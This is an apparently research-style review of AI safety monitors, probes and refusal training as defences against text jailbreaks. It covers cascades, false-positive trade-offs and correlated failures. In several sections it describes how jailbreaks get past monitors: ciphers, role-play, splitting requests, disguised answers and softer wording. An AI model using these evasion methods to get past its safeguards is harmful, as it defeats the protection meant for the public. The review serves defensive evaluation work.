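The monitor with the 1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 99% on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but its precision on the live service is 0.9%. A monitor's precision in a test is therefore a poor guide to its precision in real use unless the test has about the same share of harmful requests.

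Kramár and colleagues give wrong flags a weight of 50 and misses a weight of 5, but they apply these weights to rates, not to numbers of requests. Harmful requests are so rare in this example that one missed request raises the miss rate by a full percentage point, while one wrong flag raises the false positive rate by only 0.0001 points. One missed attack therefore counts as much as 1,000 wrongly flagged ordinary requests, despite the higher weight on wrong flags.

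How a service should respond to a flag depends on how often flags are wrong. At a false positive rate of 1%, automatic blocking would stop about 111 harmless requests for every harmful one. A developer might accept that for questions about biological weapons, where a missed request could be disastrous and a blocked user loses one answer, but flags with this error rate would be a poor basis for closing accounts.

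Human reviewers could correct many of the mistakes, but only if there are few enough flags. At five minutes each, the 10,089 flags would take about 840 hours to review, compared with about 49 hours for the 590 flags at the lower rate. Most flags are wrong even at the lower rate, which is still a good reason for human review before any serious penalty. Reviewers are too slow to check a flagged request before the user expects an answer, so the service has to block it automatically or risk sending a harmful answer. OpenAI sometimes lets the answer go out while Safety Reasoner checks it, and intervenes afterwards if necessary.

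Wrong flags also affect some users more than others. The selected Gemini probe flagged harmless cybersecurity requests almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests, so a monitor that most people never notice could regularly block a security engineer.

Some monitors assess the whole conversation instead of a single request, as the Gemini probes did in the tests with gradual attacks. Kramár and colleagues mention adding user-level measures to probes, such as the account checks OpenAI and Anthropic run, but did not test these measures.

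### Cheap monitors first, costly ones second

Running a capable language model on every request takes a lot of compute. In a cascade, a monitor that needs less compute screens every request and passes doubtful ones to a more accurate monitor. In the simplest version, the first monitor doesn't block anything, so it can flag far more requests than should be blocked.

Suppose the first monitor in the example, which uses less compute than the second, flags 95 of the 100 harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. It passes these 95 harmful and 49,995 harmless requests to the second monitor. If the second monitor then flags 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, the cascade catches about 90 harmful requests and wrongly flags about 500 harmless ones. The overall false positive rate is 0.05%, and the second monitor processes only about 5% of all requests. In practice, the harmless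 requests that reach the second monitor are unusually hard to judge, so a 1% false positive rate on them may be difficult to achieve.

Anthropic's figures are close to these. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cunningham and colleagues used a probe to screen each exchange, including the answer as it was written. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. That figure includes correct flags, so the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%. The trial could not measure recall, because nobody knows how many harmful requests the system missed.

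The saving depends on how much compute the first monitor uses. In an earlier Anthropic cascade, the first classifier took about a third as much compute to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Because it read all the traffic, it still accounted for 77% of the total compute. Using a probe as the first monitor cut the whole system's compute to about an eighth.

Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe's score. Their system accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the higher one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They give the share sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. Sending more requests to Flash eventually increased the errors, so Flash was not always more accurate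 than the probe. They did not choose at random which requests to send to Flash, because an attacker could then resend a request until it got through by chance.

The first monitor, which uses less computing power than the second, also needs a suitable criterion. OpenAI's checks only the subject of a request, while Anthropic's checks for attempted jailbreaks. A subject filter sends a student's biology homework for a second check, which uses some computing power but need not block the student. In either system, a harmful request that the first monitor clears never reaches the second.

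### Who can add a monitor, and who can leave it out

A company that builds on another developer's model can put a text monitor in front of it, because the monitor needs only the request. Several monitors are free to download. Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* runs on a single high-end graphics processor. The company is also exposed to the monitor's mistakes, and *WildGuard* warns that its errors can let harmful requests through.

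Probes are less widely available because they need the model's activations. A company that uses a model only through its developer's API usually can't see them, so the developer has to supply the probe. Someone who runs an open-weight model can train their own.

A monitor can usually be updated faster than a model's refusals. An operator can change a rule or a written policy at once, and OpenAI says it can update Safety Reasoner's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. Updating a classifier requires new examples and another training run, but the developer does not have to check whether the main model has become worse at other tasks. Kramár and colleagues saved Gemini's activations to disk, which let them train new probes on much smaller machines than Gemini requires. But a probe depends on a particular model's activations, so a new version of the model may need a new probe.

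Because a monitor is easy to change, it is also easy to remove. OpenAI lets developers decide "how, if at all" to use gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts. A company can apply a monitor to every user of a model it hosts, but it cannot impose one on people who download the weights.

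## Which of the two stops more text jailbreaks?

The clearest before-and-after test of monitors is in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025). Anthropic reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a Claude model with only its refusal training, and 4.4% of the time once monitors were added. One monitor read the requests, another read the answers, and the model could still refuse anything that reached it. The test therefore measures what input and output monitors together add to refusal training, not what an input monitor adds alone.

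### Training a monitor from written rules

The monitors' training data comes from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. Under the rules on chemical weapons, the monitors should block help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, but allow high-school chemistry and questions about household chemicals.

Sharma and colleagues gave the constitution to a model without refusal training, since a model that refuses could not write the harmful examples. The model wrote requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers then translated and paraphrased the examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. They also added harmless requests from contractors. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can write a new rule and generate examples for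 it, which is much quicker than collecting and labelling them by hand.

The input monitor is a language model fine-tuned on this data. It blocks harmful requests. It also blocks requests that try to set up a code, because a coded answer could get past the output monitor.

The output monitor has to act before the answer is complete. After each token, it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. For an answer with tokens t₁ to t_T and a label y (harmful or harmless), the main part of its training minimises

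−Σ log p(y | t₁, …, tⱼ), summed over j = 1 to T

If the monitor gives a harmful answer a 10% chance of being harmful at one token, 50% at a later one and 90% at a third, those tokens add 2.3, 0.7 and 0.1 to the training loss. Recognising harm late therefore raises the loss, so the monitor learns to detect it early.

The software around a monitor can fail too. In one early test, a fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output monitor had flagged an answer, which made it look as though a participant had found a universal jailbreak.

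### What each layer stopped

Sharma and colleagues chose ten questions about chemical weapons for the main test and generated jailbreaks by combining known techniques. They kept only those that got a harmful answer from a model without refusal training. Anthropic gives the number of prompts as 10,000. The researchers also set aside 5,681 attempts whose disguises did not appear in the monitors' training data, and the monitors were also effective against these. An attempt counted as a success only if the answer addressed the original question and covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answer, including at least two harmful ones.

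Every jailbreak in the set worked on a model without refusal training, so the 86% figure means that refusal training stopped about 14% of them. The monitors then stopped about 95% of the rest. But the test was especially hard for refusal training, because the set included many of the most effective attacks on the models of the time, which were already known to beat refusal training. Only some of the jailbreaks targeted classifiers.

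The monitors raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations) in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The monitors also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Sharma and colleagues tested the layers separately only for an earlier prototype. They had invited people to attack it for rewards of up to $15,000, and 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found a jailbreak that got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The researchers then ran a random sample of the participants' prompts on four versions of the system.

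| Version of the system | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No refusal training, no monitors | about 16% |
| Refusal training only | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input monitor | 2% |
| Refusal training, input monitor and output monitor | 0.5% |

The rates are low even without any defence, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the monitors. A softened question often produces an answer with little harmful detail. A model is also less likely to refuse it, which may partly explain why refusal training made so little difference.

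On this sample, an input monitor alone would have left a jailbreak success rate of roughly 2% to 4%, compared with 14% for refusal training alone. This is an estimate from the other figures, because no version had an input monitor without refusal training. An input monitor reads only the request, so it flags the same prompts whatever model is behind it. The monitor stopped prompts that accounted for 12 of the 14 percentage points that got past refusal training, which left 2%. The prompts that refusal training had stopped accounted for another two points, so even if the monitor missed all of them, about 4% would succeed. The estimate assumes that any prompt that works on the trained model also works on the untrained one.

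However, the prototype refused about 44% of normal traffic to Claude, far too much for ordinary use. Blocking 44% of prompts at random would have cut the 16% rate to about 9%, so the monitor was clearly doing more than that, but its 2% rate came from a system that was too strict to use. Sharma and colleagues later built a version with a false positive rate of about 1.74% on normal traffic. It did even better on the same prompts, though nobody had designed them to beat the new version.

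In February 2025, Anthropic tested another version of the monitors in a public challenge. It invited anyone to try to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by these monitors, to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and substitute words.

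The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the monitors unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them after the first successes. Even so, the challenge showed that a success rate of only 4.4% on a fixed set of prompts does not mean a determined group will fail.

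### Why Anthropic merged the two monitors

Further testing found two weaknesses in the separate input and output monitors, as Cunningham and colleagues describe in their paper on the successor system, Constitutional Classifiers++. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces and hid them among harmless material, so the input monitor missed it. Others had the model disguise its answer, which looked harmless to an output monitor that did not receive the request. Anthropic explains that these attacks could be recognised from the link between request and answer, but neither monitor received both.

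These disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions when asked normally, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. A poor answer may be useless to someone trying to make a weapon, but the difference between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

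Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the request, then checks the answer alongside the request as the model writes it. In tests with paid attackers, they counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got more than five of eight weapons questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Compute relative to separate monitors | Refusals in live traffic |
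|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output monitors | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier halved the rate of high-risk jailbreaks but cost 50% more to run than the separate monitors, because it used a larger model to check the answers. The cascade cut the cost by a factor of 5.4, although much of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software. Anthropic estimates that the final system, which uses a probe as its first check, would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

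The probe needed a special training method because each exchange in the data has only one label, while the harm may not appear until near the end. Suppose a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin in the same way. If training penalised the probe equally at every token, it would learn to give this shared opening a middling score. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at token t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ)

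where zₜ is the probe's score, averaged over 16 tokens, the sum runs over all the positions s in the exchange, and τ is a constant that they set to 1. With just two positions scoring −3 and 3, the weights are about 0.002 and 0.998. The probe can therefore treat the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, a single high score takes nearly all the weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

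On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe let through about 1.4% of successful jailbreaks, almost as few as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two also tended to make different mistakes, so when the probe flags an exchange, the final system combines their scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier.

The improvement over separate monitors looks real. The three newer systems together had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the system with separate monitors, although the questions, rewards and protected models varied. The evidence that the final system is safer than the cascade before it is much weaker. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about half the time.

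No attacker in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. In the same programme, no jailbreak of the cascade got all the questions answered as fully as an unguarded model would answer them. But outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a great deal of effort, and a similar effort might succeed against the final system.

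Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of requests that the system flagged in a month of live traffic. In their own comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report 0.073% for the separate monitors, so the drop from that figure to 0.05% is about a third.

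### Fifteen defences that need no retraining

Anthropic's monitors are not available for other companies to install. Luo and Han tested 15 defences that a company can add to a model it did not build. They ran 19 attacks on six models, selected five that worked well and differed in method, and measured how much each defence reduced their success on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. For each attack, the reduction is

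(A − A′) / A

where A is the success rate without the defence and A′ is the rate with it. Luo and Han average this over the five attacks. If a monitor cuts one attack from 80% to 20% and another from 10% to 5%, the reductions are 75% and 50%, and the average is 62.5%.

To measure how much a defence worsened answers to ordinary instructions, the test compared how often a judge model preferred the model's answers over a reference model's, with and without the defence. This part of the test used Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, so the table's figures for answer quality and for protection against jailbreaks come from different models.

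| Defence | Cut in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 19.2% | −8.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, a small input monitor | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard on requests | 70.1% | −6.7% |
| WildGuard on requests | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| All four of these input monitors | 95.4% | −11.5% |
| Best combination of changes to the prompt | 30.5% | −13.9% |
| WildGuard on exchanges | 70.8% | −6.8% |
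| Best combination of exchange classifiers | 87.6% | −9.1% |

The weakest of the exchange classifiers, which Luo and Han call output guards, cut attack success by only 15.8%. WildGuard did somewhat better when given only the requests than when given whole exchanges. Anthropic's own monitors did better with whole exchanges, but Anthropic was testing them against attackers who deliberately disguised their answers.

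Prompt Guard 2, which has only 86 million parameters, cut attack success by more than half and barely affected ordinary answers. No single change to the prompt, such as adding a safety reminder or examples of refusals, cut attack success by more than 18.1%.

Combining monitors helped because any one of them could block a request. If the four input monitors had missed attacks independently, the attacks would have kept about 2% of their original success rate. They kept 4.6%, which suggests the monitors tend to miss some of the same attacks. The comparison is rough because the reductions are averages over five attacks.

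Adding exchange classifiers reduced attack success further. Two input monitors followed by two exchange classifiers cut it by 94.6%, but reduced answer quality by 7.8% and added about half a second to each response. A larger combination cut attack success by 97.4% but added more than two seconds.

Luo and Han then tried three recommended combinations on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a different set of 200 harmful goals. Attack success fell by 90% to 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and by 85% to 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The two larger combinations barely reduced answer quality, but blocked 7% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful. A pair of input monitors blocked only 1.2% of these prompts, but reduced answer quality by 6.3% on one model and 10.1% on the other. A company that measured only one of these drawbacks could easily pick the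 wrong combination.

The comparison includes no training-time defences, but the first round gives some indication of what refusal training can do. The most successful attack, which disguises the request in a template, succeeded on 97% to 100% of goals on five of the models with 36 tries, but only 60% on Claude Sonnet 4. An attack that uses another model to rewrite requests succeeded on 81% to 95% of goals on the same five models and 12% on Claude. Fixed role-play templates did worse than plain requests on both Claude and GPT-4o, which Luo and Han attribute to modern safety training. Training probably explains much of these differences, but the models also vary in ability, and a commercial provider may run its own monitors.

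Luo and Han left out the most advanced commercial models because the attacks had almost no success on them in pilot runs, so an added defence had little to reduce. They attribute this low success rate to the providers' internal safety mechanisms, which could include both refusal training and monitors. The large percentage cuts in attack success that they report therefore apply to weaker models. They also used models without added defences to select the attacks, so an attacker who studied a particular monitor might do considerably better against it.

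### Training compared with classifiers and prompting

Yeo and colleagues trained models to state the user's intention, which worked better than common alternatives. They also tried asking models to analyse the intention first, without training them to do so. An automated rewording attack then succeeded on 32% of goals with Llama, 60% with GPT-4.1-mini and 89% with Qwen, all well above the rates after training. The instruction barely helped Qwen because the model often failed to identify the hidden purpose of a disguised request, a skill that training improved.

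Prompting could also make a model much worse at answering science questions. A written safety reminder reduced GPT-4.1-mini's score on a set of hard science questions from 61.8% to 27.7%, while the intention training reduced it by only 1.3 points. The training reduced Llama's score by more, 4.8 points, on a set of easier science questions.

In a smaller test on Llama alone, Yeo and colleagues tried OpenAI's moderation service, which checked requests and answers separately, and Llama Guard 3, which checked them together. Both classifiers made the model safer, but the rewording attack still succeeded on more than half of the goals, compared with 19% after the intention training. OpenAI's classifier also caused many more refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful, whereas the training reduced such refusals.

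Here refusal training beat monitors on the same model and against the same attack. But Yeo and colleagues had designed their training for disguised requests and compared it with general-purpose classifiers they had not adapted. Anthropic did the reverse, comparing specially built monitors with a model's existing refusal training. In both cases, the defence that the researchers had built for the purpose did better. Yeo and colleagues suggest combining the two, using a classifier to select the requests that need the slower analysis of intention.

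A few years ago, neither defence worked well even on a single subject. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024), Wang, Hughes and colleagues tried only to stop a model from helping users make bombs, to see whether a very narrow ban would be easier to enforce than a broad one. Ordinary safety training, training on attacks, and input and output classifiers were all inadequate. The researchers then built a classifier that judged the whole conversation transcript. It did better on some measures, but they could still break it.

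*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* concluded that fine-tuning might improve such classifiers. Several of the same people worked on Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic fine-tuned. In the main test, these monitors stopped more jailbreaks than versions of Claude given only written instructions for the task, and they cost less to run. The failure in 2024 is therefore stronger evidence of weaknesses in the classifiers of the time than in monitoring in general.

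### What a fair ranking would require

Attackers choose methods to suit the defence they face. A fair test would give them equal time and money to break a model with refusal training alone and the same model with a monitor alone, and count the successes. Anthropic's paid attackers always faced monitors, while Luo and Han's attacks came from tests on models without monitors. Running a fixed set of prompts against both defences is not a fair test either, because the prompts usually come from people who were trying to beat one of the defences.

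The two defences would also have to refuse harmless requests at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues did this for their classifiers by setting each one to refuse 0.1% of a standard collection of conversations. This is much harder with refusal training, which has no threshold to adjust. A developer would have to train several versions of the model, from permissive to strict, and compare each with a monitor set to the same rate of wrong refusals.

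The two defences also differ in scope. Anthropic's monitors cover a few kinds of weapon, while refusal training has to deal with fraud, harassment, self-harm and everything else a developer wants the model to decline. A monitor that stops 95% of jailbreaks about chemical weapons won't stop a request for a phishing email unless somebody also writes rules for phishing and trains the monitor on them.

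These gaps matter less to a developer deciding whether to add a monitor to a model that already refuses harmful requests. For weapons questions and the Claude models of 2024 and 2025, there is strong evidence that a purpose-built monitor stops many jailbreaks that refusal training misses. It is harder to say how much a monitor would add to a newer model such as GPT-6 Astra, which by OpenAI's count refuses more than 90% of jailbreaks aimed at cyberattacks and so would leave fewer for the monitor to catch.

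## Do the two defences fail on the same requests?

When a service uses both defences, a harmful request succeeds only if the monitor misses it and the model answers it. The share of harmful requests that get through is

P(model answers) × P(monitor misses, given that the model answers)

Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and a monitor misses 30 of the same 100. Multiplying the two failure rates gives an estimate of 6% for the share of requests that get past both defences, but that is correct only if the monitor misses answered requests as often as refused ones. The true share could be anything from zero, if the monitor catches all 20 answered requests, to 20%, if it misses them all.

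For any two defences, the share that gets through both is

am + φ√(a(1 − a)m(1 − m))

where a is the share of requests the model answers, m is the share the monitor misses, and φ is the correlation between the two kinds of failure. The correlation is 0 if the failures are unrelated and positive if they tend to fall on the same requests. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 would raise the share that gets through from 6% to 11.5%.

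### One request in three wordings

Karne tested whether wording alone could make both defences fail. It used 647 harmful requests from three public collections, with each request written at three levels of explicitness. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it with nothing softened. One version of each request was the original, and a language model wrote the other two. Two models then checked that all three versions asked for the same thing. Two people also checked 100 of the sets, and one agreed in 97 cases and the other in all 100.

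Google's open model Gemma-4-31B answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer version. For 297 of these, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful as a reply to the original request, which suggests that the indirect versions were not simply milder requests.

The monitors also did worst on indirect wording. Karne set each one to flag 1% of ordinary prompts and kept that threshold for all three versions. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests but only 15% of the indirect ones. On every version, all seven monitors caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. Their recall on the indirect versions was as follows.

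| Monitor | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

The two probes and Latent Guard use Gemma's activations. They caught more of the refused requests than any text monitor did, but fewer than a quarter of the answered ones.

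### How much each defence lets through

Karne's figures also allow a rough comparison of refusal training and a monitor on the same requests, shown in the table below. A monitor "alone" means one in front of a model that answers everything. The last column is calculated from Karne's rounded rates.

| Wording | Refusal training alone | Qwen3Guard alone | WildGuard alone | Refusal training and Qwen3Guard |
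|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 53% | 60% | 46% | 39% |
| Direct | 11% | 11% | 12% | 3% |
| Blunt | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |

Refusal training lets through fewer indirect requests than the input monitor Qwen3Guard but more than WildGuard, the other monitor. All three let through 11% to 12% of direct requests.

Gemma answers 340 of the indirect requests, and Qwen3Guard misses 74% of those, so about 252 get through when the two are used together. Qwen3Guard misses 60% of indirect requests overall. If the two defences failed independently, it would also miss 60% of the requests that Gemma answers, and 204 would get through. The correlation between their failures is about 0.3.

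The overlap matters proportionally more for direct requests. Multiplying the two defences' overall failure rates predicts that 8 will get through both, but about 22 do. Multiplying can therefore be most misleading when both defences look strong.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to refusal training, because Gemma had eight chances to answer each request. A user who asked only once would get fewer answers. The ranking also depends on the monitor's threshold. Of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were softened, Qwen3Guard let through 245 at a false positive rate of 1% and 164 at 2%. Karne set no matching limit on how many harmless requests Gemma could refuse.

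The result also depends on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. When Karne set the 1% threshold on a different collection of real conversations, Qwen3Guard let through 330 of the 344. A company that calibrates a monitor on one kind of traffic may get quite different protection on another.

### Why soft wording gets past both

Karne's explanation is that blunt wording makes a model more likely to refuse and a monitor more likely to flag, even when the underlying request stays the same. To test this, Karne measured how strongly Gemma's activations pointed in the harmfulness direction, using the spread of scores on ordinary prompts as the unit. Refused requests averaged 3.1 to 4.9 units, depending on the wording, while answered ones averaged 1.2 to 1.5. For the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were softened, the softer wording lowered the score by 3.8 units. A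 similar measurement inside Qwen3Guard fell by 2.1 units on that model's own scale.

This helps explain why reading the activations did not solve the problem. Latent Guard's threshold is 2.1 units on the same harmfulness signal. The average refused request scores above it and the average answered request scores below it, so Latent Guard tends to miss the harmful requests that Gemma answers.

Karne also tried to change Qwen3Guard's verdict without changing the text. For half the requests, Karne calculated the average difference in its activations between the indirect and blunt versions. Adding this difference to the activations for the answered indirect requests in the other half raised the share flagged from 26% to 100%. Adding half the difference raised it to 91%, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

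Bluntness seems to have affected the monitor's verdict separately from harm. After Karne removed the part of the change along the monitor's harm direction, the rest still made Qwen3Guard flag 85% of the requests. A change calculated entirely from harmless requests made it flag 96%. But removing one direction may leave information about harm elsewhere in the activations, and Karne tried this on only one monitor.

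Another explanation is that Gemma answers milder requests and the monitors miss them because they are mild. Karne therefore sorted the requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, the four text monitors taken together caught refused indirect requests 1.13 to 1.88 times as often as answered ones. Differences in severity within a category could still explain part of the gap.

The pattern also appeared with a second model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests, but the gap on those requests almost disappeared for gpt-oss-safeguard. The evidence on blunt wording is weaker because Gemma answered only 12 blunt requests. Human annotators usually agreed on which version was indirect, but often ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. All the requests were single messages in English, so the study did not test how the defences overlap in longer conversations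 or other languages.

### Why adding monitors helped so little

A company could add a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven monitors on the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were softened. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 153. The best pair let through 108, but it also flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. If gpt-oss-safeguard alone were set to flag the same share of ordinary prompts, it would let through 116.

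If a pair of monitors flags a request whenever either one does, each needs a stricter threshold to keep the pair's flags to 1% of ordinary prompts. This cancelled the benefit of having two monitors, and no such pair beat the best single monitor. Using all seven monitors let through 184 requests. Averaging the two monitors' scores worked better for one pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which let through 133.

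Luo and Han got much better results by combining monitors, but answer quality fell more. Karne tested how much of the benefit remains when the number of false positives stays the same.

Monitors that work in very different ways may have fewer failures in common. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on actions that an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database. Two language models each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the language models, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent.

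That result came from a fixed collection of actions, with no attacker trying to get round the rules. The rules missed 52.9% of the part of the collection they weren't designed for. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, so the overlap would probably not stay low under a deliberate attack.

### Training a monitor on all three wordings

Retraining the monitor worked better than stacking. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and kept the other 197 for testing. Gemma had answered 105 of those 197 in their indirect form. The table shows the monitor's recall on those 105 and on 24 outside collections of harmful requests. It also shows false positives on harmless requests in indirect wording and on harmless requests with violent words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

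| Training data | Recall on answered requests | Outside recall | Indirect harmless requests flagged | Harmless requests with violent words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24% | 44% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 46% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 64% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 55% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
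| The same, with extra protection for harmless requests | 88% | 52% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

Training the monitor on three wordings of the harmful requests almost eliminated the misses, but it also learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of danger and flagged about one in six harmless requests phrased indirectly. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings mostly corrected this. With that training, the monitor would miss about 12 of the 105 harmful requests that Gemma answered, compared with 80 before. It also gave much more similar scores to the requests Gemma answered and those it refused, so the monitor's remaining misses should overlap less with Gemma's.

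The monitor still flagged far more harmless requests with violent words than it had originally. For the last version, Karne added harmless requests containing such words in all three wordings, and penalised the monitor during training for departing from the original monitor's verdicts on harmless requests. This roughly halved the false positives on violent words but made the monitor worse at catching persuasive requests.

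Karne tried a more obvious fix, which made things worse. It added to the monitor's training data 1,350 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, taken from a standard test of over-refusal. When the harmful training data was in its original wording, recall on the answered requests fell to 4%. When the harmful data covered all three wordings, recall on those requests stayed high, but the improvement on outside collections disappeared. The added requests were mostly indirect, so the monitor had apparently learned to treat indirect wording as safe.

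The 89% recall was measured on requests rewritten by the same method as the training data, so a company should expect lower recall on its own traffic. The outside collections are a better guide, and the gain there was smaller, at 11 percentage points. Karne repeated the main training on Llama Guard 3 and raised its recall on answered requests from 5% to 90%, but the retrained model flagged 30% of the harmless requests with violent words. The extra protection lowered that share to 13%.

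### When an attacker adapts to the defences

Karne did not adapt the requests to the monitors, whereas a real attacker can keep trying until something works. *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna, the open model with weak refusals. The safeguards included text filters, activation probes and a guard model (a text classifier built from a language model). An automated attacker adjusted its prompts to each safeguard.

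The first version of the study reported that safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful goals. For the revised version, the researchers added a control by running the same attack several times on Vicuna without safeguards. Goals that succeeded in one run tended to succeed in another, with a correlation of about 0.62. Pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65, so their failures did not clearly overlap more than the successes of two runs without safeguards.

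The safeguards still did not fail independently, but much of the overlap arose because some goals were easier than others. By one estimate, these differences accounted for 71% of the association on Vicuna and 34% on Llama 2, which has stronger refusals. This does not rule out Karne's explanation, because Karne compared different wordings of the same request. The difficulty of the goal therefore cannot explain why softer wordings got past both the model and the monitors.

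One result on Llama 2 closely matches Karne's main point. A probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts (64%), but outcomes were almost the same as with no safeguard, because the model would have refused most of those prompts anyway. The block rate therefore greatly overstated the probe's usefulness.

Alotaibi and colleagues also attacked the safeguards as a complete system. They first estimated the attack success rate by counting the goals on which every safeguard had failed when tested separately. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, the estimate was 47% on Vicuna and 1.3% on Llama 2, but the actual rates were 57% and 6.3%. Even an estimate that accounts for overlap can therefore understate the attack success rate if researchers test each safeguard separately.

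The same problem arose with harmless requests. When the seven safeguards were tested separately on Vicuna, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused under at least one of them. The complete system refused 83. Some safeguards changed the prompt or the model's instructions, which led to refusals that no safeguard caused alone.

The guard model was the most effective safeguard, but how much it helped depended heavily on the attacker. It cut the first attacker's success rate on Vicuna from 74% to 3%. A second attacker, which used a language model to rewrite its requests, succeeded 22% of the time without safeguards and 19% with the guard model. These experiments used small, old models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial systems. But the experiments show that the overlap between the two defences' failures, measured against one attacker, may not hold for another.

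### Do the production results disagree?

Anthropic's results look much better than Karne's. In the main test of Constitutional Classifiers, monitors stopped about 95% of the jailbreaks that had got past Claude's refusal training. This figure is close to a measure of recall on answered requests, and the best monitor in Karne's study had a recall of only 55% on those requests when the wording was indirect.

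The findings are compatible because the studies used very different monitors and requests. Karne tested general-purpose monitors that read only the request. Anthropic's monitors were specialised and trained on many wordings, much like the training that helped Qwen3Guard. Anthropic's output monitor could also catch an answer that stated plainly what the request only implied.

Whether the two defences fail on the same requests also depends on the type of jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on jailbreaks that had already worked against three older open models. It caught 98% to 100% of those that added an unusual string of text, but only 0% to 18% of those that used persuasion. An unusual string may defeat the model but make the attack easier for a monitor to recognise, while persuasive wording can hide the harm from both.

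Luo and Han's results fit this explanation too, since WildGuard did much better against their chosen jailbreaks than against the indirect requests that Gemma answered. The two tests used different models and settings, so the type of request may explain only part of the difference.

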